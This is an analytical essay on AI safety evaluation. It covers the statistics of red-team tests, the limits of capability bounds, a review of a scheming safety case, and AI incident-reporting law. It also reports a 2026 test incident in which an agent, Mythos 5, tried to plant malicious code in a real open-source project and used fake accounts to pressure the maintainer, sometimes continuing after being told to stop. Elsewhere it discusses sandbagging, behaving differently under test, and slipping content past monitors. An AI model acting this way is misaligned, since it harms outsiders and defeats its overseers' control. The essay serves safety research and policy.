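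For biology, forecasters can at least try to predict the results of uplift trials. Those surveyed by Parry and colleagues overestimated the success rate with AI in the laboratory trial. They also expected that rate to be more than twice the rate without AI, but that difference did not appear. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a statistical forecast, in which researchers use past trials to estimate how benchmark scores translate into uplift, then predict a new model's uplift from its scores. With so few comparable trials, such a formula could fit the old results well and still fail on the next model. Even a formula that worked would predict only how much a model helps volunteers with a harmless task, not how many people will try to make a weapon or whether anyone will stop them.

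## What a passed evaluation entitles anyone to claim

Developers have to decide whether to release a model before they know how people will misuse it, so they rely heavily on tests that the model has passed. Suppose a company sends its chatbot 520 requests for help with poisoning someone, and the chatbot refuses every one. The company could then make any of four claims, which need different kinds of support:

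| Claim | What it needs besides the 520 refusals |
|---|---|
| The testers saw no failure | Accurate scoring of the replies |
| The chatbot passed the test | A rule for what counts as passing, preferably fixed in advance |
| The chatbot will be safe in use | Evidence that real requests resemble the test, and an estimate of how many there will be |
| The chatbot can't help a poisoner | Evidence that no other prompt, tool or further training would make it help |

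Whether a chatbot passes depends on the rule for passing as well as on the chatbot. If the company had allowed a failure rate of 1%, the chatbot could have helped with 5 of the 520 poisonings and still passed. Even a well-designed test may support only a narrow claim. Batalis gives the example of a test in which a model looks for errors that someone has added to published laboratory protocols. Finding them isn't direct evidence that the model could help a user work out why a real experiment failed. A model that misses them might also still be useful in a real laboratory.

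### The rule of three

A clean result does limit how often the chatbot is likely to fail. Suppose it fails on each request with probability p, independently of the other requests. The chance of no failures in n requests is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably consistent with a clean result, statisticians usually look for the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

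(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. For 520 requests without a failure, it gives an upper limit of about 0.58%, and the exact figure is 0.57%, or 1 in 174. If the chatbot failed more often than that, the company would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

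The rule became well known through a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a later paper, recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that a technique is safe because none of their patients has had a particular complication. A surgeon who has done 30 operations without a death can only rule out a death rate much above 10%.

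The rule assumes independent trials, but benchmarks often contain many prompts built from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the standard correction, which is to divide n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between replies to prompts from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 520 prompts carry roughly as much information as 153 independent ones.

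The rule also assumes that the scorer notices every failure. If the scorer misses half of them, the upper limit doubles to about 1.1%. The limit applies only to requests like those in the test. A chatbot that refuses requests in English but answers them in Welsh could pass an English test with no failures, however often it fails in Welsh.

Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. Prompts within the sets were more than three times as similar to each other as they were to the real messages. This is unsurprising, since most people don't ask chatbots for harmful things. A comparison with real attacks would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

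### How much a clean result should change anyone's mind

Kaur's paper, from July 2026, is about red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. It asks how far a clean result should shift belief between two possibilities, that a model's harm rate is p or that it is only half of p. Kaur chose half because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most commonly claim. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the clean result is in each case:

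likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio near zero means it strongly favours the lower rate. Multiplying the starting odds by the ratio gives the updated odds.

Suppose the company initially considers harm rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely. A run of 138 clean prompts is half as likely at the 1% rate as at the 0.5% rate, so the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 33%. After 520 clean prompts, it is about 7%.

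The same test is nearly useless for a rarer harm. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a model with the higher rate would get through 520 prompts cleanly 59% of the time, and a model with the lower rate 77% of the time. The ratio of these two pass rates is 0.77, so a pass lowers the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 44%.

Rearranging the formula gives the number of clean prompts needed to reach a chosen ratio, τ:

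n ≥ ln(τ) ÷ ln[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2)], or about −2 × ln(τ) ÷ p

Kaur calculates these numbers for several standards of evidence:

| What the clean result should achieve | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Leave a model with rate p less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
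| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Testing for a harm that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many prompts. Kaur assumes that a benchmark can feasibly include at most 100,000 independent trials. With that many, a clean result can halve the odds only if the harm rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. For rarer harms, Kaur recommends that developers look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

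The exact boundary depends on that assumed maximum, and a developer that could run a million independent trials could lower it to 1.4 in a million. The choice to compare p with half of p matters less, since the required numbers would fall only by half if the alternative were a harm rate of zero. Their rarity would therefore make rare harms hard to test for even under a less demanding comparison than Kaur's.

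The right standard of evidence depends on what a mistake would cost. Kaur derives it from the starting odds and from how much worse it would be to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one:

τ = 1 ÷ (cost ratio × starting odds)

If a wrongful release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the starting odds are even, τ is 0.01. The company then needs the numbers in the last row of the table. A set of 520 prompts is too small even for a harm rate of 1%, although it would be enough if the company already had good reason to think the model safe.

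Skilled testers can get much more evidence from each trial than a fixed list of prompts can. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a team of attackers would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. The team would therefore be one ninth as likely to fail against a dangerous model as against an acceptable one, a likelihood ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.9. At a harm rate of 0.1%, about 4,400 clean prompts would provide as much evidence as the team's failure. But if the team would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, the ratio would be only two thirds, and its failure would be much weaker evidence.

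A company therefore can't interpret a failed attack unless it knows how often the same attack works on other models. Kaur recommends trying it on a model that testers know to be dangerous, and finds that developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often attacks on them succeed. Testers can also easily overcount their trials. An expert who sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the previous reply, has run only one trial.

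### When a clean result outweighs a failure

One failure might seem to be better evidence than any number of refusals, but this depends on how common the harm is. With 520 prompts, Kaur's formulas give these shifts in the odds between a rate of p and a rate of half that:

| p | After no failures | After one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 times towards the lower rate | 7 times towards the lower rate |
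| 0.2% | 1.7 times towards the lower rate | 1.2 times towards the higher rate |
| 0.1% | 1.3 times towards the lower rate | 1.5 times towards the higher rate |
| 0.01% | 1.03 times towards the lower rate | 1.9 times towards the higher rate |

A model with a 1% harm rate would fail about five times in 520 prompts, so only one failure is good news, and none is better. Almost every model with a 0.01% harm rate would pass, so a clean result is no surprise, while a failure nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate. The two results are equally strong evidence at a harm rate of about 0.13%, and at a lower rate in a larger test.

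A clean result helps estimate how often a model does something harmful, but it is almost no evidence about whether the model could ever do so. Suppose a model that knows how to make a poison reveals the recipe once in a million requests. It would pass a test of 520 requests 99.95% of the time, and a model that didn't know the recipe would always pass. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.9995, so passing barely changes the odds that the model knows the recipe. A backdoor with a secret password is even harder to detect, because every test without the password may be clean.

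A failure that testers can reproduce is much stronger evidence of capability. If the testing procedure would find the capability in only 1% of models that lack it, finding it multiplies the odds that the model is capable by about 100. Kaur warns against comparing this 100 directly with the 0.77 from the clean benchmark, since the 100 concerns whether the model can do something and the 0.77 concerns how often it does.

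### From 520 requests to 10,000 a day

Even a low failure rate can produce many failures when a large number of people use a model. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, uses the simplest formula for this:

expected failures = number of queries × failure rate

Suppose the company's chatbot answers 10 million queries a day, and 1 in 1,000 asks for dangerous help of the kind in the test. If the chatbot fails on 0.1% of those 10,000 queries, the company should expect 10 failures a day, with almost no chance of a day without any. Yet the same chatbot had a 59% chance of passing the 520-request test without a failure.

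The company doesn't know the true rate, but the rule of three gives an upper limit of 57 failures a day, which is a useful worst case but a poor forecast. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn that using such limits in later calculations to be cautious may backfire. For example, if the company knows from long use that its old chatbot fails 20 times a day, assuming 57 for the new one would be a reason to keep the old one, even though the new one may well be safer.

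Winkler and colleagues prefer a Bayesian estimate, like the one in the ransomware example. If the record of similar chatbots counts as much as seeing 1 failure in 2,000 requests, then adding the 520 requests without a failure gives an estimated rate of 1 in 2,520, or about 4 failures a day. This estimate depends on those chatbots really being similar.

The number of failures also depends on what counts as one. Broadwater put 90 risky prompts to several models 100 times each. Per 100,000 replies, a small Google model, Gemma 3N, gave 5,361 harmful ones and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B gave 1,262, so the Google model's failure rate was about four times as high. When Broadwater also counted replies in which the model failed to refuse, the ratio rose to 11. Counting gibberish as well brought it down to 2.5, because the OpenAI model produced much more of it. These rates are for risky prompts, so multiplying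 them by all of a company's traffic would greatly exaggerate the number of failures.

A single refusal doesn't show that a model will always refuse the same request, because language models choose their words partly at random. In all four models tested, Broadwater's repeated sampling revealed failures on prompts that had produced none in three replies.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this randomness to learn more from each prompt than whether the model passed. For every test query, they estimate the probability that the model gives a harmful reply, which may be 1 in 10,000 even if the model refused when they tried it. The chance of at least one harmful reply to n queries is then:

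1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If each of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one is 63%. In practice, a few queries are much more dangerous than the rest. The researchers found that the highest probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows, so they fitted a line to the ten highest in a small test and extended it to many more queries.

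When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. This improves on the rule of three, which would give the same limit for 900 near misses as for 900 firm refusals. In most of their experiments, they measured the probability of particular harmful words or sentences, which is quicker than judging whole replies but less realistic. The method also assumes that later queries resemble those in the test and that attackers don't adapt, so it can help a developer prepare for many more users of the same kind, but not for a new kind of attack.

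### Lower and upper bounds on capability

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can set lower bounds on a model's capability but not upper ones. A model that breaks into a test network can do at least that much, but when a model fails to break in, the testers may have used the wrong prompts or tools, and they have no principled way to tell whether they have seen the most it can do.

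The main example is a 2024 test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of memory errors in software. Other researchers then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% of the errors when allowed one attempt at each, and all of them when allowed several.

The rule of three does give an upper bound, but only on how often a model fails when people test it in a particular way. It doesn't limit how much anyone could ever get the model to do. The first testers of GPT-4 Turbo could have repeated their test a million times and measured the 5% very precisely, without getting any closer to 71%.

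Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves a version of the lower-bound claim mathematically, describing a model and its evaluator by which inputs each can tell apart. A model that notices every difference the evaluator does, and more, can answer as if it noticed only what the evaluator does. Passing can therefore show that the model is at least as discerning as its evaluator, but not that it is no more discerning. A less discerning model can't fake this, because it has to give the same answer to inputs it can't tell apart.

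It follows that if a model imitates a weaker one exactly, no test of its behaviour can expose it. Mahran concludes that arguing from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability requires assuming that the model is cooperating. The proof does not show that real models can manage such an imitation, because it does not consider whether a model could work out all the necessary answers. A real one might well make mistakes. Barnett and Thiergart note that a model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it.

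The usual reply is that a decision requires only a probabilistic bound, not proof that a disaster is impossible. Developers could record how much people raise models' test scores after release, and allow for a similar rise in the next model. Suppose scores on a hacking test rose by more than 25 points for only one of 20 earlier models. If a new model scores 40 and the danger threshold is 70, the developer could say that the model will probably stay below the threshold, with roughly a 1 in 20 chance that its score will rise above 65.

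The reply is good for misuse by people with fewer resources than the evaluators. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle assess misuse if they were better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities, for instance because only they had a version of the model without safety training. But Barnett and Thiergart also considered it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 would miss important threats.

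But the bound depends on the future resembling the record. GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71% would have far exceeded a 25-point allowance. The record also helps little with a model that acts on its own against its developers' wishes, because such a model might use abilities that no human tester had brought out. A probabilistic bound for that danger would need evidence other than past test scores.

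### Safety cases

A safety case is meant to combine such evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The developer states a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. Reviewers then look for "defeaters", which are reasons a step in the argument might fail.

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The argument had two main steps:

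1. To cause severe harm in this way, a model would need to be as good at acting in secret as the most skilled humans, and would also need a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities, because it did badly on tests of them.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) describes a review of this argument by six people, who worked on it about a day a week for three months. They doubted the first step because serious damage doesn't always require secrecy. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, although nobody had been hiding anything. A model with permission to make a similar change might also cause serious damage without hiding anything.

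The tests in the second step were also narrower than they looked. Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness were variations on one task, in which the model had to realise that it couldn't finish its work without changing a configuration file. The reviewers thought only two of the five stealth tests, one on covering up traces and one on getting prohibited content past a monitor, gave meaningful support to DeepMind's claim.

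The reviewers compared how likely the results would be if each claim were true with how likely they would be if it were false, which is the reasoning behind Kaur's likelihood ratio. They gave their verdicts in words because they thought any numbers would be too subjective. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in real use. In real use, a model may have memory, extra tools and more information about its surroundings, which a test of the model alone would not capture.

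Their most general criticism was that DeepMind had given no argument that behavioural tests alone are sufficient evidence for such a claim. DeepMind relied almost entirely on tests, whereas engineers in other industries who claim that a dangerous failure won't happen combine testing with formal analysis, operating experience, the reasons behind the design, checks on how the company works, and independent assessment.

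Barrett and colleagues add that systems capable of severe harm must typically be shown to have a failure probability of about one in a billion. By the rule of three, supporting that figure through testing alone would take about 3 billion independent trials without a failure. They don't say whether the probability is per task, per hour or per year, which matters greatly for an AI system, but the handful of tests that DeepMind used would be too few to support it under any plausible unit.

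The review also has limits. The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe, and they had little contact with DeepMind. They judged the safety case by the standard for a decision to deploy a model, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for that purpose or meant it as research. They praised DeepMind for publishing it and said its gaps reflect the state of the whole field. DeepMind had itself listed several of the weaknesses, including the possibility that the model scored poorly because the testing was poor.

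An argument may exist even though none has been given, but the reasons for doubting upper bounds on capability suggest that more tests of the same sort would not supply it. DeepMind would do better to add different kinds of evidence, such as records of how well its staff detect harmful code changes that someone has deliberately planted.

Even a sound safety case goes out of date. DeepMind expected its argument to cover Gemini 2.5 Pro's immediate successors for up to four months. The reviewers object that during those months the company would be trying to improve some of the abilities whose absence it was relying on, since models are more useful when they can plan and understand their surroundings. They recommend that a safety case state in advance which observations would invalidate it.

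## Near misses and the rules on what must be reported

A developer that states in advance which evidence would undermine its safety case still has to decide whom to tell if it finds such evidence. Lawmakers have begun to make that decision for developers, and they have had to specify whether an event must be reported when it injures nobody.

Three of the five texts are laws. California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, and the amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026. The other two are bills in the U.S. House of Representatives: Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act*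 (2026), from June, and Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from July. Both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

### Which events count

Under SB 53, developers of the largest models must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

1. Someone accesses, changes or copies a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
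2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such deception.

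Deception is the only kind of incident that can count without any harm. Earlier versions of the bill were broader. A September analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists changes that lawmakers made to address opponents' concerns. One limited certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Others dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

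The injury condition makes the rule on stolen weights hard to apply. Suppose thieves copy a model in March, and in November someone uses the copy to make a poison that kills a person. The theft becomes reportable only in November, and only if the developer learns that its model was involved, which is unlikely because the developer gets no logs from a stolen copy. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But read literally, the 24-hour rule covers only events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, so it would not apply to a theft that hasn't yet hurt anyone, no matter how dangerous the thieves are.

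California does collect information about hazards, mainly through reports on models rather than the event reports from which it learns about harm. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

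New York's legislature started from a broader definition. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, covered events such as the theft of a model's weights, a critical failure of its controls, or a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested, if they gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, but a theft that raised this risk could count even if it harmed no one. The 2026 amendments substituted narrower definitions, close to California's, but kept the 72-hour reporting deadline.

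The FRONTIER Act uses California's four categories but drops the injury condition from two of them. Any unauthorized access to a model's weights would count, and so would any loss of control. The bill's definitions don't explain what "loss of control" means. The term could cover an agent that ignores one instruction to stop, or it could be limited to a model that nobody can shut down.

The AI Incident Reporting Act would go furthest. It would give developers seven days to report a model's attempts to evade oversight, deceive its operators or gain unauthorized access to systems. They would also have to report some capabilities, such as the ability to give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons. These capabilities are hazards in the engineering sense, so a developer could have to report to the government before anything had gone wrong.

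The bill also has a clause for near misses. It covers events that were reasonably likely to happen and would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety, but that only luck or someone other than the developer prevented. The clause doesn't apply if the developer's own safeguards stopped the event. This distinction is sensible because a safeguard's success, unlike luck, is some evidence that it will work again.

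The EU's definition of a serious incident excludes near misses because it requires an actual result: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. But it covers more kinds of harm than California's definition, and one victim is enough. For example, if an AI system led an employer to discriminate against job applicants, that could be a serious incident in the EU even if nobody was injured.

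| Text | Weights stolen, no injuries | Control lost, no injuries | Model deceives its developer, no injuries | Dangerous capability found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | No | Yes, if catastrophic risk materially increases | No |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Yes, with evidence of increased risk | Yes, with evidence of increased risk | Possibly | No |
| RAISE Act as amended | No | No | As in California | No |
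| FRONTIER Act | Yes | Yes | As in California | No |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Yes | Yes | Yes, outside some tests | Yes, if serious enough |
| EU AI Act | No, unless it leads to another listed harm | No, unless it leads to another listed harm | No, unless it leads to a listed harm | No |

### Early warning, and its costs

The main argument for reporting incidents that harmed no one is that each developer sees only its own. When an agent attacks the wrong target during one test, the attack might be a fluke or the result of a badly written prompt. But if three companies see it happen in the same summer, the cause is probably something their models or tests have in common, and a regulator who receives all three reports can warn other developers.

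Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of aviation mistakes and close calls from American pilots, controllers and others. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a fine or suspension, though this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA runs the scheme because people were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them.

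Opponents of broad rules worry that they would produce too many reports. Read literally, the AI Incident Reporting Act covers any attempt by a model to "circumvent safeguards", and agents do this in small ways, for example by fetching a blocked file from another website. Suppose a company's agents carry out 10 million tasks a day and one task in 100,000 includes such an attempt. The company would have to file 100 reports a day, and officials could easily miss a serious one. The bill directs the Commerce Department to minimize undue burdens, so the number of reports would depend largely on the department's guidelines.

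Serious incidents can be rare in a company's records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had acted against real systems. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access. A second scan of those found four incidents, all of which Anthropic already knew about, and no others as serious. A report of those four would be much more useful to a regulator than the 9.2 million transcripts. But an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three of the four because it left out some tests that also had internet access, which shows that a company can underreport in good faith if it looks only where it expects trouble.

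Broad rules may also punish honest testing. If every finding can lead to a lawsuit, the easiest way to have fewer incidents to report is to test less. This is the reason to exclude some behaviour that appears only in tests from reporting requirements.

The exclusion in the AI Incident Reporting Act applies only if an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour was the sole cause, the model was not in production use, and the behaviour doesn't indicate what the model would do in deployment. The last condition is awkward for developers because they usually run such tests to learn about deployment, but to rely on the exclusion they have to argue that their own test was unrepresentative.

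The bill would also stop anyone from using a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, except to enforce the reporting rules. A court could still hold the developer liable based on information from other sources. I think this protection is worth having, because a regulator can't learn from reports that companies are afraid to write. But the bill goes too far by also barring federal, state and local governments from using the information to regulate the developer. Agencies could still use it to prevent a risk to public safety, but they would probably have to regulate someone to do that.

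### The July 2026 test

On July 28, 2026, the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) noticed unusual data leaving one of its research systems. The institute had been testing whether AI agents could solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. To see the most the models could do, it had given them internet access and switched off their developers' filters against cyber misuse.

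UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the task and affected or targeted real people and organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. UK AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

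UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although it acknowledges that some actions had a limited real-world effect. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the actions "impacted real people and organizations". These accounts are compatible because the model lied to a stranger and wasted that person's time, which is at most a small harm, while the large harm that the code could have done never happened. "Near miss" is a fair description, and UK AISI calls the margin narrow in several cases because it depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

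The test's design contributed to the misbehavior. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to complete within its intended scope, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. UK AISI has no clear indication of similar activity outside tests.

The institute acted even though no harm had occurred. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and resumed most of its work around October 1, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring. If it had counted only injuries and damage, it would have had no reason to pause or add these safeguards.

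### What the replays added

UK AISI then investigated whether Mythos 5 had mistaken real people for part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident from just before the model submitted the malicious code. They used simulated tools so that nothing the model did could reach the real internet. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their working history with a summary. The researchers added evidence to that summary that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, then let the model continue. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would do harm.

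After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, but even after 16 edits it kept attacking in every replay. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. The sample is small, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but any rate in that range is worrying after an explicit instruction.

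Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 new simulated scenarios and tested eight models on them. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and the other four in 1% or less. The July event was therefore not an isolated result of one faulty prompt.

The low figures for newer Anthropic models are harder to interpret, because those models often suspected that their alignment was being tested and may have behaved well for that reason. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Astra's figure may instead be too high, because the model stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might behave better if it believed the target was real. The researchers still advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in simulations as important evidence, because Mythos 5 also called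 real targets simulated.

### The same event under each rule

None of these texts was written for a British government test, and some were not in force in July 2026. Leaving aside jurisdiction and dates, and assuming that each rule covers Mythos 5, the results would be roughly as follows:

| Text | Would the event count? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | It injured nobody, and the model deceived a stranger, not its developer |
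| RAISE Act as first passed | Probably | The model acted in a way no user had requested, and the event arguably showed increased risk |
| RAISE Act as amended | No | As in California |
| FRONTIER Act | Unclear | It depends on the meaning of "loss of control" |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Probably | The model sought unauthorized access, and an outsider stopped it |
| EU AI Act | No | No serious harm resulted |

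The OECD's definitions would make it an AI hazard, and the AI Incident Database would probably file it as a near harm.

California's deception clause doesn't cover the event because it applies only when a model deceives its developer. The exclusion for tests doesn't apply, since the institute was measuring hacking ability, not trying to provoke deception. If Mythos 5 had instead hidden its actions from Anthropic's monitors, the event could have counted without any more damage, provided it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. This limit has some logic, since a developer that its own model can fool may not be able to rely on any of its other safeguards. But it leaves out a model that deceives the public while its developer isn't monitoring it.

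Under the FRONTIER Act, the institute arguably lost control on July 25, when an agent began acting against outsiders without anyone noticing. One could also argue that it never lost control, because the agents didn't break out of their test environment and staff shut them down as soon as they looked. The Commerce Department should settle this in guidance before any company has to guess whether a similar incident counts as a loss of control.

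The AI Incident Reporting Act could apply to the event under two clauses. The first covers seeking unauthorized access. Its exclusion for tests probably doesn't apply, because the evaluation was meant to elicit attacks on a simulated network, not on real people. The second covers near misses. It gives the conduct of a third party as an example of what might prevent an incident, and the maintainer's refusal fits that example well. But the clause also requires that the incident was reasonably likely and would have posed a serious risk to public safety. The replays can't establish whether the event met this requirement, because they measured how often models attempt an attack, not how often maintainers are deceived by one or how many people use the software.

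Timing is also a problem for any rule that depends on evidence of increased risk. UK AISI published the replay results on October 23, 87 days after it discovered the incident. New York's original law would have required a report within 72 hours, when the developer would have had one alarming transcript and little idea whether it was typical. The House bill on incident reporting handles this better because it requires an early report, followed by supplements as more information comes in.

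Near-miss clauses would not close every gap in the reporting rules. In the four incidents that Anthropic found in its own records, its models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems after testers had told them they were in a simulation with no internet connection. These incidents were not near misses, because the intrusions succeeded. But without a death, an injury or damage on a catastrophic scale, they would probably fall outside California's definition too.
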